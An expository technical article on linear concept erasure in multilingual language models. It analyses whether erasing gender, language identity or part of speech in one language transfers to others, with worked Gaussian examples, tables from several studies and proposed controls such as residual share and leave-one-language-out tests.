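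This failure is easy to miss because pooled erasure makes the mean for all women equal to the mean for all men. A gap remains within each language, but the English and French gaps point in opposite directions and cancel. A gender probe trained on the mixed data would do no better than chance, while one trained on French alone would be 80% accurate.

If the class balance differs between the languages, the between-language term adds a multiple of μ_F − μ_E, a direction that identifies the language. Men are more common in the French biographies, so a text being in French is evidence that its subject is a man, and the eraser treats this direction as part of gender.

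Pooling languages with different gender ratios can make erasure fail where single-language erasure would have worked perfectly. Suppose both languages have the same gender difference vector, of length 5, and every French vector also has an added offset of length 10 perpendicular to it. Suppose also that the pool has equal numbers of texts from each language, with men making up 53.7% of the English texts and 71.5% of the French ones. The between-language term then tilts the deleted direction about 21 degrees away from gender, so the pooled eraser removes part of the difference between English and French and leaves part of gender in place. On test sets with equal numbers of women and men, a new probe gets 81% in each language after pooled erasure, compared with 50% after erasure fitted on English alone. With an offset of length 5, the pooled figure is 68%.

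He and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital data when they used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After erasure, an attacker with access only to the representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure appeared to work. But chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. These are medical images, not text, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the groups are.

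### Deleting one direction per language

Deleting each language's difference vector solves the pooling problem. For English and French, this means deleting the span of δ_E and δ_F, which makes the class means equal within both languages, whatever the angle between the vectors and whatever the class balance. He and colleagues do the equivalent for images with a variant of LEACE that removes one direction per diagnosis group. Fitting it requires the group labels, but applying it does not, since the result is a single map for all the data. A multilingual version would likewise need no language detector. The number of deleted directions grows with the number of languages and classes, since 18 part-of-speech tags could require deleting 17 directions for each language.

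A probe trained on mixed data may still beat chance after this without the erasure having failed, because the representations still show which language a text is in, and men are more common in the French texts. When the two languages are pooled equally, someone who sees only the languages of two biographies, one of a man and one of a woman, can pick out the man 59.5% of the time, guessing at random when the languages match. Removing this signal too would mean erasing language identity. The fair test is therefore to train a new probe within each language.

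The guarantee covers only the languages used in the fit. Removal transfers to a held-out language when its difference vector lies in the span of the difference vectors already deleted. Adding languages to the fit enlarges this span but may help very little.

For example, suppose every language's difference vector has length 5 and is the sum of a common part and a private part, and each private part is perpendicular to the common part and to all the other private parts. Let the cosine between any two languages be c. After we delete the vectors of m source languages, the squared length of what remains in a held-out language is

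25 × (1 − mc² / (1 + (m − 1)c)).

With c = 0.777, a new probe in the held-out language has 94% accuracy after erasure with one source language, 92% with two, 91% with three and 89% with ten. Accuracy never falls below 88%, however many languages we add. Adding languages improves the estimate of the common part, but erasure still leaves the held-out language's private part intact.

Erasure should transfer better than this between real languages if related languages share directions that others lack. French and Spanish, for example, could share a gender direction that English lacks. Spanish data would then help erase gender in French more than data from an unrelated language would. Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure, the method of Shao and colleagues, deletes directions for many subsets of the source languages in turn, but all of those directions come from the source languages'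 class means. A direction that only the target language uses would survive, except for any part that lies in the span of the deleted directions.

### What each encoding predicts

Neither erasure transfer nor probe transfer is enough to identify the encoding. Erasure transfers when languages share an encoding, but also when they share only its span, and distinguishing these cases requires a recentred probe. Probes transfer when languages share an encoding, but also when they have a strong common component, and distinguishing these cases requires a new probe after erasure. The predictions below assume linear probes and enough fitting data to keep sampling noise small.

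| Encoding | Class-mean differences in the two languages | Source probe on the target, recentred | New target probe after source erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Same directions, with the classes in the same positions | Nearly as accurate as the target's own probe | At the baseline |
| Parallel | Perpendicular directions | At chance | As accurate as before erasure |
| Partial sharing | Some directions in common, others private | Accurate if the common part is large | Well above the baseline unless the private part is very small |
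| Shared span, different class positions | Same span, with the classes in different positions | At chance or below | At the baseline |

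## Removing gender across English, French and Spanish in multilingual BERT

The cosine of 0.777 in the Gaussian example comes from a 2022 experiment by Gonen and colleagues on a single model, multilingual BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They knew of only one earlier result on how multilingual models represent gender, Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov's finding that the same neurons partly encode it in different languages.

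### The biographies and the borrowed probes

The texts are short third-person biographies. The English ones follow an existing dataset, built by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines of the form "NAME is a(n) OCCUPATION". The French and Spanish ones follow a later extension of that dataset. Neither dataset was online, so Gonen and colleagues crawled the biographies again with the original scripts. They left out German because the crawl returned too little of it.

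The gender labels are binary and come from a heuristic based on names and pronouns, so they reflect the gender a text suggests. The researchers dropped professions with fewer than 500 biographies and split the remaining biographies into training (65%), development (10%) and test (25%) sets with the same mix of professions.

| | Biographies | Women | Men | Majority baseline | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
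| English | 255,682 | 118,344 | 137,338 | 53.7% | 28 |
| French | 42,773 | 12,196 | 30,577 | 71.5% | 19 |
| Spanish | 46,931 | 12,867 | 34,064 | 72.6% | 27 |

The English, French and Spanish biographies come from separate crawls, not from translation, so the three samples describe different people in different mixes of professions.

Using averaged last-layer vectors, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict gender in one language and applied it unchanged to the others:

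| Test language | English probe | French probe | Spanish probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.27% | 98.10% | 97.29% |
| French | 95.97% | 97.50% | 94.61% |
| Spanish | 84.04% | 84.10% | 85.97% |

A gender probe trained on one language scores only 1.2 to 2.9 points lower on another language than that language's own probe. The gap is this small without recentring the thresholds, so the offsets between the languages' centres are probably mostly perpendicular to the gender direction.

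Gender is much harder to predict in Spanish, where even the Spanish probe beats the baseline by only 13 points. The researchers don't discuss why. One plausible reason is that Spanish usually omits subject pronouns, which would leave fewer cues in the text and make the labels less reliable.

### The borrowed erasures

The researchers then ran 100 rounds of INLP in each language, training SVMs on that language's biographies. They chose 100 because it was enough to remove gender within all three languages. After deleting one language's 100 directions from the representations of every language, they measured how well logistic regression could still predict gender:

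| Test language | Before erasure | After English erasure | After French erasure | After Spanish erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

Erasure with a language's own data lowers accuracy to the majority baseline in all three languages. Erasure with another language's data lowers it by only 1.2 to 3.1 points. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the French accuracy before erasure is 97.8% in this table and 97.5% in the previous one.

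The researchers describe the effect across languages as virtually nil, which is fair as a description of how much gender remains, but the borrowed erasures did remove something. After French erasure, the classifier's error rate on English biographies rises from 0.7% to 2.4%, a change too large to be chance with about 64,000 English test biographies. More gender survived than in the Gaussian example, where a new probe in the same setup reached about 93% accuracy, possibly because real data clouds are not round.

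The profession check shows that deleting 100 of the 768 dimensions does little damage by itself. Erasure with another language's data lowered profession accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Erasure with a language's own data lowered it more, from 79.9% to 78.1% in English, from 73.0% to 68.2% in French and from 57.8% to 51.8% in Spanish. Gonen and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the correlation between gender and profession.

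### Comparing the gender subspaces

To see why a gender probe transfers between languages when erasure does not, the researchers compared the languages' gender subspaces. They projected the English representations onto the 100 directions of the English gender subspace, then removed the 100 French gender directions from the result. They used principal component analysis to plot the cumulative variance explained by the components. Removing the French directions would barely change this curve if the languages shared no gender directions, and would reduce it to zero if they shared all of them. For English and French, the curve dropped part of the way.

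Even 100 random directions would remove about 13% of the variance on average, so the researchers repeated the step with a random projection of the same size. The French gender directions removed more than the random ones did. The researchers also checked that deleting the English directions from the English gender subspace left nothing, as it must.

In another control, they replaced the English gender subspace with a random one. The gender subspace held much more variance, and they suggest this is because gender is prominent in texts about individual people. Another explanation is that the variance in a model's representations is usually very uneven across directions, and classifiers may favour the directions where it is large. Two INLP subspaces would then overlap more than two random ones even if their labels were unrelated. Better controls would have been INLP on an unrelated label, or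 random directions weighted by the data's variance, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues used for their own random projections.

The next comparison was between individual classifiers. INLP trains its classifiers in order, so the researchers could compute the cosine between each of the 100 English classifiers and each of the 100 French ones. The three highest values were all between classifiers from the same round:

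| Round | Cosine between the English and French classifiers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.453 |
| Average absolute value over all 10,000 pairs | 0.037 |

Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so an average of 0.037 is only slightly above chance. After the first few rounds, the two languages' classifiers are nearly unrelated.

Finally, the researchers measured each classifier's accuracy in its own language and in the others. The first two or three classifiers were about as accurate in the other languages as in their own. Later ones were clearly less accurate in the other languages, which fits the pattern in the cosines.

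### What the researchers concluded

Gonen and colleagues concluded that both results occur because the languages share their dominant gender directions, while each weaker direction is specific to one language.

In the erasure table, a new French probe reaches 95.1% after English erasure, so the mean vectors for French women and men still differ outside the 100 English directions. Neither a fully shared encoding nor a fully parallel one fits both tables.

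The claim that there are many gender directions, ranked from shared to language-specific, is less secure. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that linearly readable gender in each language depends on a single difference vector, which INLP's SVMs remove only gradually. The three matching pairs of classifiers may therefore be parts of one common component rather than three separate gender features.

The size of the private component is also hard to estimate. Because real clouds of representations are uneven, accuracy could be 95% after erasure whether the private component is large or the languages share nearly everything.

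### Do French and Spanish have extra cues?

French and Spanish mark gender in places where English does not. French uses *né* ("born") for a man and *née* for a woman, and many job titles change, as with *directeur* and *directrice*. If the model represents these cues along their own directions, those directions can't be found from English data.

French and Spanish erase each other's gender no better than English does, though they should if this were the main explanation. A French probe scores 94.9% after Spanish erasure and 95.1% after English erasure, and a Spanish probe scores 82.6% after French erasure and 82.8% after English erasure. These 0.2-point gaps are within sampling error for test sets of about 11,000 biographies. Related languages have no advantage in the probe results either, since the English probe beats the Spanish one on French text by 1.4 points. Extra cues in French also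 can't explain why an English probe still scores 97.6% after French erasure.

A broader version of this explanation is still possible. English has its own gender cues, since *his* and *her* depend on the owner's gender, whereas French *son* and *sa* agree with the thing owned and Spanish *su* doesn't vary. If each language's gendered words shift the averaged vector in somewhat different directions, erasing gender in one language should fail to remove it in any other, which is what happened. This would explain where the language-specific directions come from, so it is compatible with the researchers' account.

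Grammatical gender appears to be present in the same layer of the same model. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, put about 6,000 inanimate nouns each from Spanish and French into neutral template sentences. For each language, they took the difference between the mean vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns as the grammatical-gender direction. They then deleted that direction from the vectors of 100 pairs of occupation words, such as *acteur* and *actrice*. By their measure, 78% of the gap between the masculine and feminine forms remained in Spanish and 77% in French, so the grammatical gender of things and the gender of people seem to overlap only partly. They did not test whether deleting the Spanish direction works in French.

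Shao and colleagues also cite grammatical gender as a reason gender debiasing transfers poorly between languages. The 2022 tables support this only weakly, because debiasing transfers to Spanish about as poorly from French as from English.

### Do the texts differ in content?

A gender direction also reflects the professions that correlate with gender in its sample. Different mixes of professions can therefore make the English and French difference vectors point in different directions, even if the model encodes gender identically in both languages. Some such difference is likely here, because the English data cover 28 professions and the French data only 19.

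The profession check is consistent with this. Removing gender lowered the profession classifier's score by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish. The French and Spanish gender subspaces therefore probably contain more information about professions. The smaller French and Spanish samples could also have produced noisier subspaces, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

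The surviving signal is more than occupational stereotype. A probe could hardly predict gender with 95% accuracy from occupation alone when the baseline is 71.5%, so it must also be using direct cues such as pronouns. The content explanation remains possible, though, because a tilted eraser also leaves part of those cues behind.

This would be easy to test with the English data alone, by splitting the biographies into two groups with different professions, fitting the erasure on one group and training a new probe on the other. If the probe could still predict gender, a failure between English and French would be weak evidence of a difference between the languages. One could also hold content fixed by using translated biographies. Gonen and colleagues did neither, so differences in content could still explain at least some of the result.

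### Are the later directions noise?

The researchers kept 100 directions for every language, even where INLP had converged sooner, to make all the subspaces the same size. So many of the later directions probably have little to do with gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured INLP's side effects on word vectors after each round. Most of the change in similarity scores came between rounds 8 and 14, when a gender probe was already close to the baseline. Replacing every round after the eighth with a random projection gave almost the same scores. They list the 2022 gender study among those that used INLP as a research tool, and recommend that future studies of this kind consider mean projection instead.

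Noise in the later rounds would weaken one of the arguments for language-specific gender directions. We would expect low cosines between the later English and French classifiers if those classifiers were mostly noise, and two INLP runs on separate halves of the English data might produce cosines just as low. The researchers had plenty of data for that comparison, with about 166,000 English training biographies, but they did not make it.

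However, noise in the later directions cannot explain why erasure failed across languages. Deleting extra directions can only remove more information from the target language, and a probe that relied on chance patterns in its training data would not reach 95.1% on new French biographies. Poor estimates of the gender subspace don't explain the failure well either, because erasing each language's own subspace did bring its probe down to the baseline.

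The cosine of 0.777 between the early English and French directions compares the weights of two SVMs, but the transfer condition depends on the difference between class means. Xiao and Li compared these two ways of finding a direction for grammatical gender. Averaged over several models and types of context, deleting the class-mean direction closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, while deleting the SVM direction closed 77%. If the two methods also give different results for biographies, the cosine between the English and French class-mean differences could be quite far from 0.777. Computing it would take only the four class means.

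### One layer of one model

Gonen and colleagues looked only at the last layer, so their data don't show what happens in the others. Erasure probably has difficulty transferring in the last layer because the model uses that layer to predict hidden words during training, and so has to distinguish "she" from "elle" there even though both refer to a woman. Chang and colleagues found the closest match between languages in layers six to eleven of XLM-R, which suggests that the middle layers would be better to try.

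Studies of grammatical gender give some reason to expect differences between layers. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat examined the intermediate layers of multilingual BERT and measured how well grammatical gender information transfers between languages. Xiao and Li, who also used only the last layer, cite earlier evidence that the encoding of grammatical gender changes from layer to layer and that higher layers may carry more of the transferable part. If so, the middle layers may not be better. Neither study fitted an eraser for a person's gender in one language and tested it in another.

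### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on a newer model. Shao and colleagues came closest. They fitted INLP on English biographies and applied it to French and German ones in multilingual BERT, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, also using the last layer. But they measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly recognised men's and women's professions, rather than whether a new probe could still predict gender.

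English INLP changed the French gap from 22.8 to 22.3 points in multilingual BERT, from 25.0 to 26.1 in LLaMA and from 23.1 to 22.7 in Mistral. These results don't show whether the erasure transfers to French, because it changed the English gap by only 0.2 points in each model.

SAL gives a better comparison because it had a clear effect when Shao and colleagues fitted it on French itself:

| Model | French gap before erasure | After SAL fitted on French | After SAL fitted on English |
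|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 22.8 | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 21.7 |

In all three models, French data reduced the gap much more than English data did, as expected from the 2022 result. The German results were less consistent. In LLaMA, SAL fitted on German cut the German gap by 5.2 points, while SAL fitted on English left it unchanged. In multilingual BERT, fitting on English cut it by 4.5 points and fitting on German by only 0.3. The outcome measure may be too noisy for a firm conclusion, and a gap can shrink while gender remains easy to decode.

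Other work, using different methods on newer models, has found more sharing between languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B use many of the same internal features for a grammatical concept in different languages. *Dual Debiasing* (2025), which cites the 2022 study's question, found that editing a model with prompts in one language reduced gender stereotypes in another, although prompts in the target language worked better for one of the two kinds of bias studied.

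The clearest success is with negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used a direction estimated from English to remove negation in other languages, and succeeded in 88% to 99% of cases in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. This is easier than erasure because only the model's output has to change. Acting on the dominant direction may be enough for that, even if a new probe could still find negation along other directions.

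## Measuring what remains decodable in a language left out of the erasure

After English erasure, a new probe predicts gender with 95.1% accuracy in French and 82.8% in Spanish. The higher French accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that more gender information survived in French. A classifier that ignored the text would score 71.5% in French and 72.6% in Spanish, and before erasure the Spanish probe exceeded its baseline by much less than the French probe did. A fair comparison needs a probe trained to find whatever gender information remains, a score that accounts for the baseline, and several controls.

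### Why the probe must be retrained

English erasure removes the direction that an English probe uses, so reusing that probe on French would not show what remains decodable there. A French probe trained before the erasure isn't a good test either, because any drop in its accuracy shows only that the projection moved the vectors away from those the probe was trained on.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied networks trained on small symbolic tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Jiang deleted the direction a probe used and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In one network the accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

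In multilingual models, a probe trained before an erasure can score far lower afterwards than a newly trained one. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied language identity, meaning which language a text is in. They used 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages to find ten directions that separate the languages, then deleted those directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A probe trained before the deletion fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, where chance is about 9%. A probe trained after the deletion never scored below 99.7%, so judging by the old probe alone would make the erasure look mostly successful when it wasn't.

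The old probe also fell, to between 19% and 36% in the same three models, when the researchers instead deleted the ten directions of greatest variance, which they found without using language labels. Its earlier fall was therefore not evidence that the original ten directions were about language.

### The residual share

The residual share is the fraction of a probe's advantage over the majority baseline that survives the erasure:

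residual share = (accuracy after erasure − majority) / (accuracy before erasure − majority).

It is 100% if a new probe does as well as the original one and 0% if it only matches the baseline. For example, the Spanish majority baseline is 72.58%, and English erasure lowers Spanish accuracy from 85.7% to 82.8%. The residual share is

(82.8 − 72.58) / (85.7 − 72.58) = 10.22 / 13.12 = 77.9%.

The same calculation for every pair of languages in the experiment by Gonen and colleagues gives this table:

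| Test language | Points above baseline before erasure | Share left after English erasure | After French erasure | After Spanish erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.6 | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| French | 26.3 | 90% | 0% | 89% |
| Spanish | 13.1 | 78% | 76% | −1% |

English erasure lowered the French probe's accuracy by 2.7 points and the Spanish probe's by 2.9. The Spanish loss was proportionally larger because that probe had been only 13.1 points above its baseline. It lost 22% of that advantage, while the French probe lost 10% of its own. The researchers describe the effect across languages as virtually nil, which fits English much better than Spanish.

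The share becomes noisy when the original probe barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is then small. The Spanish test set has about 11,700 biographies, so the standard error of the Spanish shares is up to 4 points. The difference between 78% and 76% could therefore be sampling error, but the 12-point difference between Spanish and French after English erasure is probably real.

The share also doesn't measure how far the erasure moved the class means. If each language's women and men form Gaussian clouds like those in the earlier example, but in their real proportions, the observed drops imply that French erasure shrank the gap between the English class means by about 20%, and that English erasure shrank the French gap by 19% and the Spanish gap by 15%. By this calculation the Spanish means moved least, even though Spanish lost the largest share of its decodable signal. When two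 classes already overlap, a small shift removes a large part of the probe's advantage. The 78% therefore doesn't show that Spanish shares more of its gender encoding with English than French does.

### Controls

A residual share near 100% or near 0% can have several causes, and each of these controls removes one of them:

| Control | What to do | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Own-language erasure | Fit the eraser on the target language and test it on new text in that language | The method doesn't work in any language |
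| Random subspace of equal rank | Delete the same number of random directions | Any deletion of this size would lower accuracy |
| Independently trained model | Delete the concept subspace found in a model trained from a different random start | Any subspace learned for this concept would have the same effect |
| Other information intact | Train a probe for a different property before and after erasure | The eraser damaged everything, including the concept |
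| Balanced classes | Use equal numbers of each class in every language | The languages differ only in how common each class is |

The 2022 experiment passes the own-language control, with shares of about 0% in all three languages. Gonen and colleagues used random projections when they compared the gender subspaces, but not as a control for the erasure results. We can estimate what that control would have shown from the Gaussian example, where deleting 100 random directions out of 768 shortens the gap between class means by about 7%. That would lower English accuracy from 99.3% to about 98.9%. French erasure lowered it to 97.6%, so deleting the French gender directions probably removed more gender information than deleting random ones would have.

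Jiang also deleted random directions with variance within 20% of the probe direction's, because variance differs across directions. The number of deleted directions matters too. On a bracket-counting task, three of five networks lost less than 4% of their accuracy above chance when 32 random directions were deleted from a 128-dimensional layer. All five lost between 31% and 64% when 100 were deleted. A large drop after a targeted deletion of that size is therefore weak evidence about the target.

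Riemenschneider and Frank used an independent-model control in their arithmetic models. The control erases a subspace taken from a separately trained model. Two models trained from different starting points usually place the same concept along unrelated directions, so erasing the other model's subspace should have no more effect than erasing a random one. If it has as much effect as erasing the other language's subspace, the erasure result is not evidence that the two languages share directions within one model.

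The 2022 experiment used profession to measure other information. A retrieval benchmark can also measure it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove the source of a document, such as a newspaper or a legal database, from its vector. The same erasers did not hurt performance on legal and news search tasks whose data had not been used to fit them.

Erasing language identity can make other information easier to use. With one multilingual model, a search for the French or German counterpart of a Swiss court summary ranked the right document first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% after.

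The random-direction control is most useful alongside a test of whether other information survives. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) used LEACE to reduce a linear language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance. Image-text matching performance changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as when the same number of random directions were deleted. However, these checks cover only the properties researchers choose to test, so an eraser could pass them all and still damage something else.

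If the biographies had equal numbers of women and men, the same Gaussian gaps would give residual shares of about 97% in English (instead of 96%), 93% in French (instead of 90%) and 88% in Spanish (instead of 78%). Part of the apparent difference between the languages therefore probably comes from the larger proportion of men in the French and Spanish samples.

Researchers who can't rebalance their data can report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. On one very uneven dataset of program code, Jiang found that balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy differed by as much as 55 points.

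### Leaving one language out

Testing a single source and target language can give a misleading result if the two are unusually similar or different. Leave-one-language-out testing reduces this risk. With eight languages, for example, researchers fit the eraser on seven, train a new probe on the eighth and compute its residual share. They repeat this with each language held out in turn.

Researchers should use the held-out language's labels only to train and score the probe. They must choose the layer, the number of directions and the stopping rule without looking at that language, because otherwise it would influence the erasure. They also need to compare each held-out score with the share still decodable after an erasure fitted on the held-out language alone, and after one fitted on all the languages together. If the first share is not close to 0%, the method itself is at fault. If the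 second is also high, adding the missing language to the fit wouldn't solve the problem.

The biographies would allow three such tests, including one that fits on English and French and measures gender in Spanish. Gonen and colleagues fitted every eraser on one language, so their results don't show whether fitting on two languages removes more than fitting on one. The random control also has to delete as many directions as the eraser, so an eraser that deletes one direction for each of seven languages needs a comparison with seven random directions.

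The average score over left-out languages depends on which languages are chosen. Shao and colleagues designed their multilingual eraser for cases where the target language has no data but similar languages do, and they tested it on eight languages and five demographic attributes. They acknowledge that most of their languages are European and that the method depends on a shared space, which very different languages may not have. Leaving out Spanish while French stays in the fit is an easier test than leaving out every Romance language. A developer who wants to erase a concept in Swahili would learn more from the worst held-out score, or from a test that leaves out whole language families, than from an average over European languages.

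### Nonlinear probes

A concept can remain in the representations even when a linear probe gives a residual share of 0%. Suppose a projection leaves women's biographies at −2 and 2 on one coordinate and men's at −1 and 1. Both class means are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight. A small neural network can still classify every biography correctly by using its distance from 0.

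Linear erasers often leave this kind of trace. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier's accuracy on a protected attribute fell only from 88.0% to 84.5% after LEACE. Chance is 50%, so 91% of the accuracy above chance remained. Accuracy was still 75.8% after the paper's own method reduced the representations from 300 dimensions to 75.

MANCE (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) is an eraser designed for such traces. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then moves each representation in the direction that makes the prediction harder. It moves them only along directions in which nearby natural representations already vary, because an unrestricted step could produce a vector unlike any the model produces and damage other information. After every eight steps, it trains a new network to detect any remaining trace of the concept. The strongest version,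 MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a small projection that reduces the difference between the spreads of the two classes.

Avitan and colleagues' scoring method is useful for any eraser. They train a new network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the erased representations. Leakage, the numerator of the residual share, is that network's accuracy minus the majority baseline. Damage is the drop in accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target is gender. The researchers set a limit on damage and compare the lowest leakage each method achieves within it.

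The 39 text experiments covered three concepts (gender, safety, and sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with the user) in 13 language models. Among the earlier methods in this table, Obliviator was the strongest at nonlinear erasure.

| Method | Leakage with at most 1 point of damage | Experiments at chance | Leakage with at most 3 points of damage | Experiments at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
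| LEACE | 18.3 points | 5 | 18.6 points | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 points | 7 | 13.8 points | 7 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 points | 13 | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points | 19 | 0.0 points | 32 |

MANCE++ clearly erases more than the linear methods, but its averages leave out the experiments where it exceeded the damage limit. It stayed within the one-point limit in 33 of 39 experiments and the three-point limit in 37, and the omitted experiments are probably the hardest. Gender was difficult to erase because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender decoding to chance in 3 of 13 models with one point of damage and in 12 of 13 with five points.

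Removing the difference in spread explains much of the improvement. Adding only that projection to LEACE cut leakage from 18.6 to 8.9 points at the three-point limit. Nonlinear erasure is therefore harder to transfer than linear erasure, because the English and French classes would have to match in spread as well as in mean.

Avitan and colleagues did not test a second language. MANCE takes its permitted directions from neighbours among the original representations. If those representations were all English, a French vector's nearest neighbours would lie in a different region of the space, so the permitted directions could well be wrong for it.

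Their leakage scores apply to one type of network, and a larger network might recover more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also trains new classifiers for both the erased concept and a useful property, but it varies the strength of the erasure to trace the whole trade-off instead of setting fixed limits on damage.

It makes sense to compute the residual share for a held-out language with both a linear and a nonlinear probe. Training on shuffled labels gives each probe's chance level. Punglia and colleagues did this for their linear probe and got 8.6% to 9.3%, close to the expected one in eleven.

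### Language identity in languages left out of the fit

Language identity is a convenient concept for held-out tests because every text comes with its label. The held-out language is a value of the concept that was missing when the eraser was fitted, whereas in the gender test the eraser was fitted on examples of both women and men from other languages. The question is whether the new language's centre differs from the others' only along directions that already separate the fitted languages.

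In an early study, *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran INLP for 20 rounds on 15 languages in multilingual BERT. They then clustered the last-layer word vectors and measured how closely the clusters matched the languages. The match fell from 80.5% to 11.4% after the projection, but they reported no separate score for languages that were not used to fit the projection.

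*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2026) fitted LEACE on 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages, including English, Russian, Japanese and Telugu, and held out German, Turkish, Dutch, Ukrainian, Indonesian and Swahili. It used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In plots of the erased representations, sentences in the fitted languages were mixed together, while sentences in the held-out languages still formed loose clusters.

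After the erasure, a newly trained linear classifier still identified the held-out languages with almost 100% accuracy. German and Dutch are close relatives of English, and Ukrainian is a close relative of Russian, so including a related language in the fit was evidently not enough to erase them. The directions that LEACE deleted did carry some information about the held-out languages, because the deleted parts of their vectors also separated them clearly. This is expected if the subspace is only partly shared across languages.

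The classifier's accuracy on the fitted languages also stayed above chance, at about 50% to 80%, which corresponds to a residual share of roughly 45% to 80% if the original accuracy was close to 100%. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they fitted the eraser on one collection of translations and trained the classifier on another, and that the classifier may also have overfitted. Accuracy on the held-out languages should therefore be compared with that 50% to 80% range rather than with chance.

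The results of Punglia and colleagues also suggest that what remains decodable depends on the text. Their ten directions cover every difference between the eleven language centres on the competition problems they used for fitting. The condition in *LEACE* implies that, once these directions are removed, no linear probe should be able to identify the language of those problems. They trained their probes on a different set of 250 grade-school problems, where language remained almost perfectly decodable. The centres of the same languages must therefore differ along other directions on that set.

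Those ten directions accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared difference between the vectors of the same grade-school problem in two languages, measured at the layer where the overlap was smallest. With another method, the researchers could delete 100 directions. In one model, these covered 74% of the difference on competition problems outside the fit, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions. After the deletion, new probes still identified the language at least 99.7% of the time.

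Editing the directions did affect what a model wrote. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers weakened them in the middle layers and strengthened them near the output. The version that improved maths accuracy most raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

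## Removal tests on part of speech, grammar and sentiment

Tests on part of speech, grammar and sentiment are less direct than those on gender and language identity, where researchers have fitted an eraser on some languages and then trained a new probe on another. Some studies erase the concept carefully but only in English. Others cover many languages, but they switch off features that a particular probe relies on, swap one value of a concept for another, or subtract a language's average vector. These last three operations can all succeed in cases where erasure would fail.

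### Part of speech in English

In one of two part-of-speech removal experiments in *LEACE*, the researchers erased 18 coarse tags from English BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted words. The LEACE method, which deleted 17 directions, did little harm before layer 8 and the most harm in layer 11. INLP did the most harm in layer 6, but it deleted far more directions, and a classifier still beat the majority baseline afterwards. Linear probes read part of speech best from layers earlier than layer 11, so a cross-lingual test that uses a single layer may have to choose between the layer where a concept is easiest to read and the layer where it matters most to the model's output.

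The other experiment erased part of speech from every layer of seven language models, a procedure the researchers call concept scrubbing. They fitted an eraser on the first layer's input, applied it, ran the changed vectors through that layer, fitted the next eraser on the result, and so on through the last layer. They had to fit the erasers in sequence because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive. A tagging program labeled about 4.2 million tokens, and the researchers evaluated on a separate sample of the same size.

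The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, meaning the average number of bits it needs to predict each byte of text. Lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
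| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletions of the same size barely changed the loss, so the models depend heavily on the directions that carry part of speech. It is harder to say how heavily, because every model did worse than the frequency-only predictor after SAL, as did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. Losing part of speech can't explain that, since the frequency-only predictor uses no context and so has no part-of-speech information about the next word either. The erasure must also have pushed these models into states where their predictions were badly wrong.

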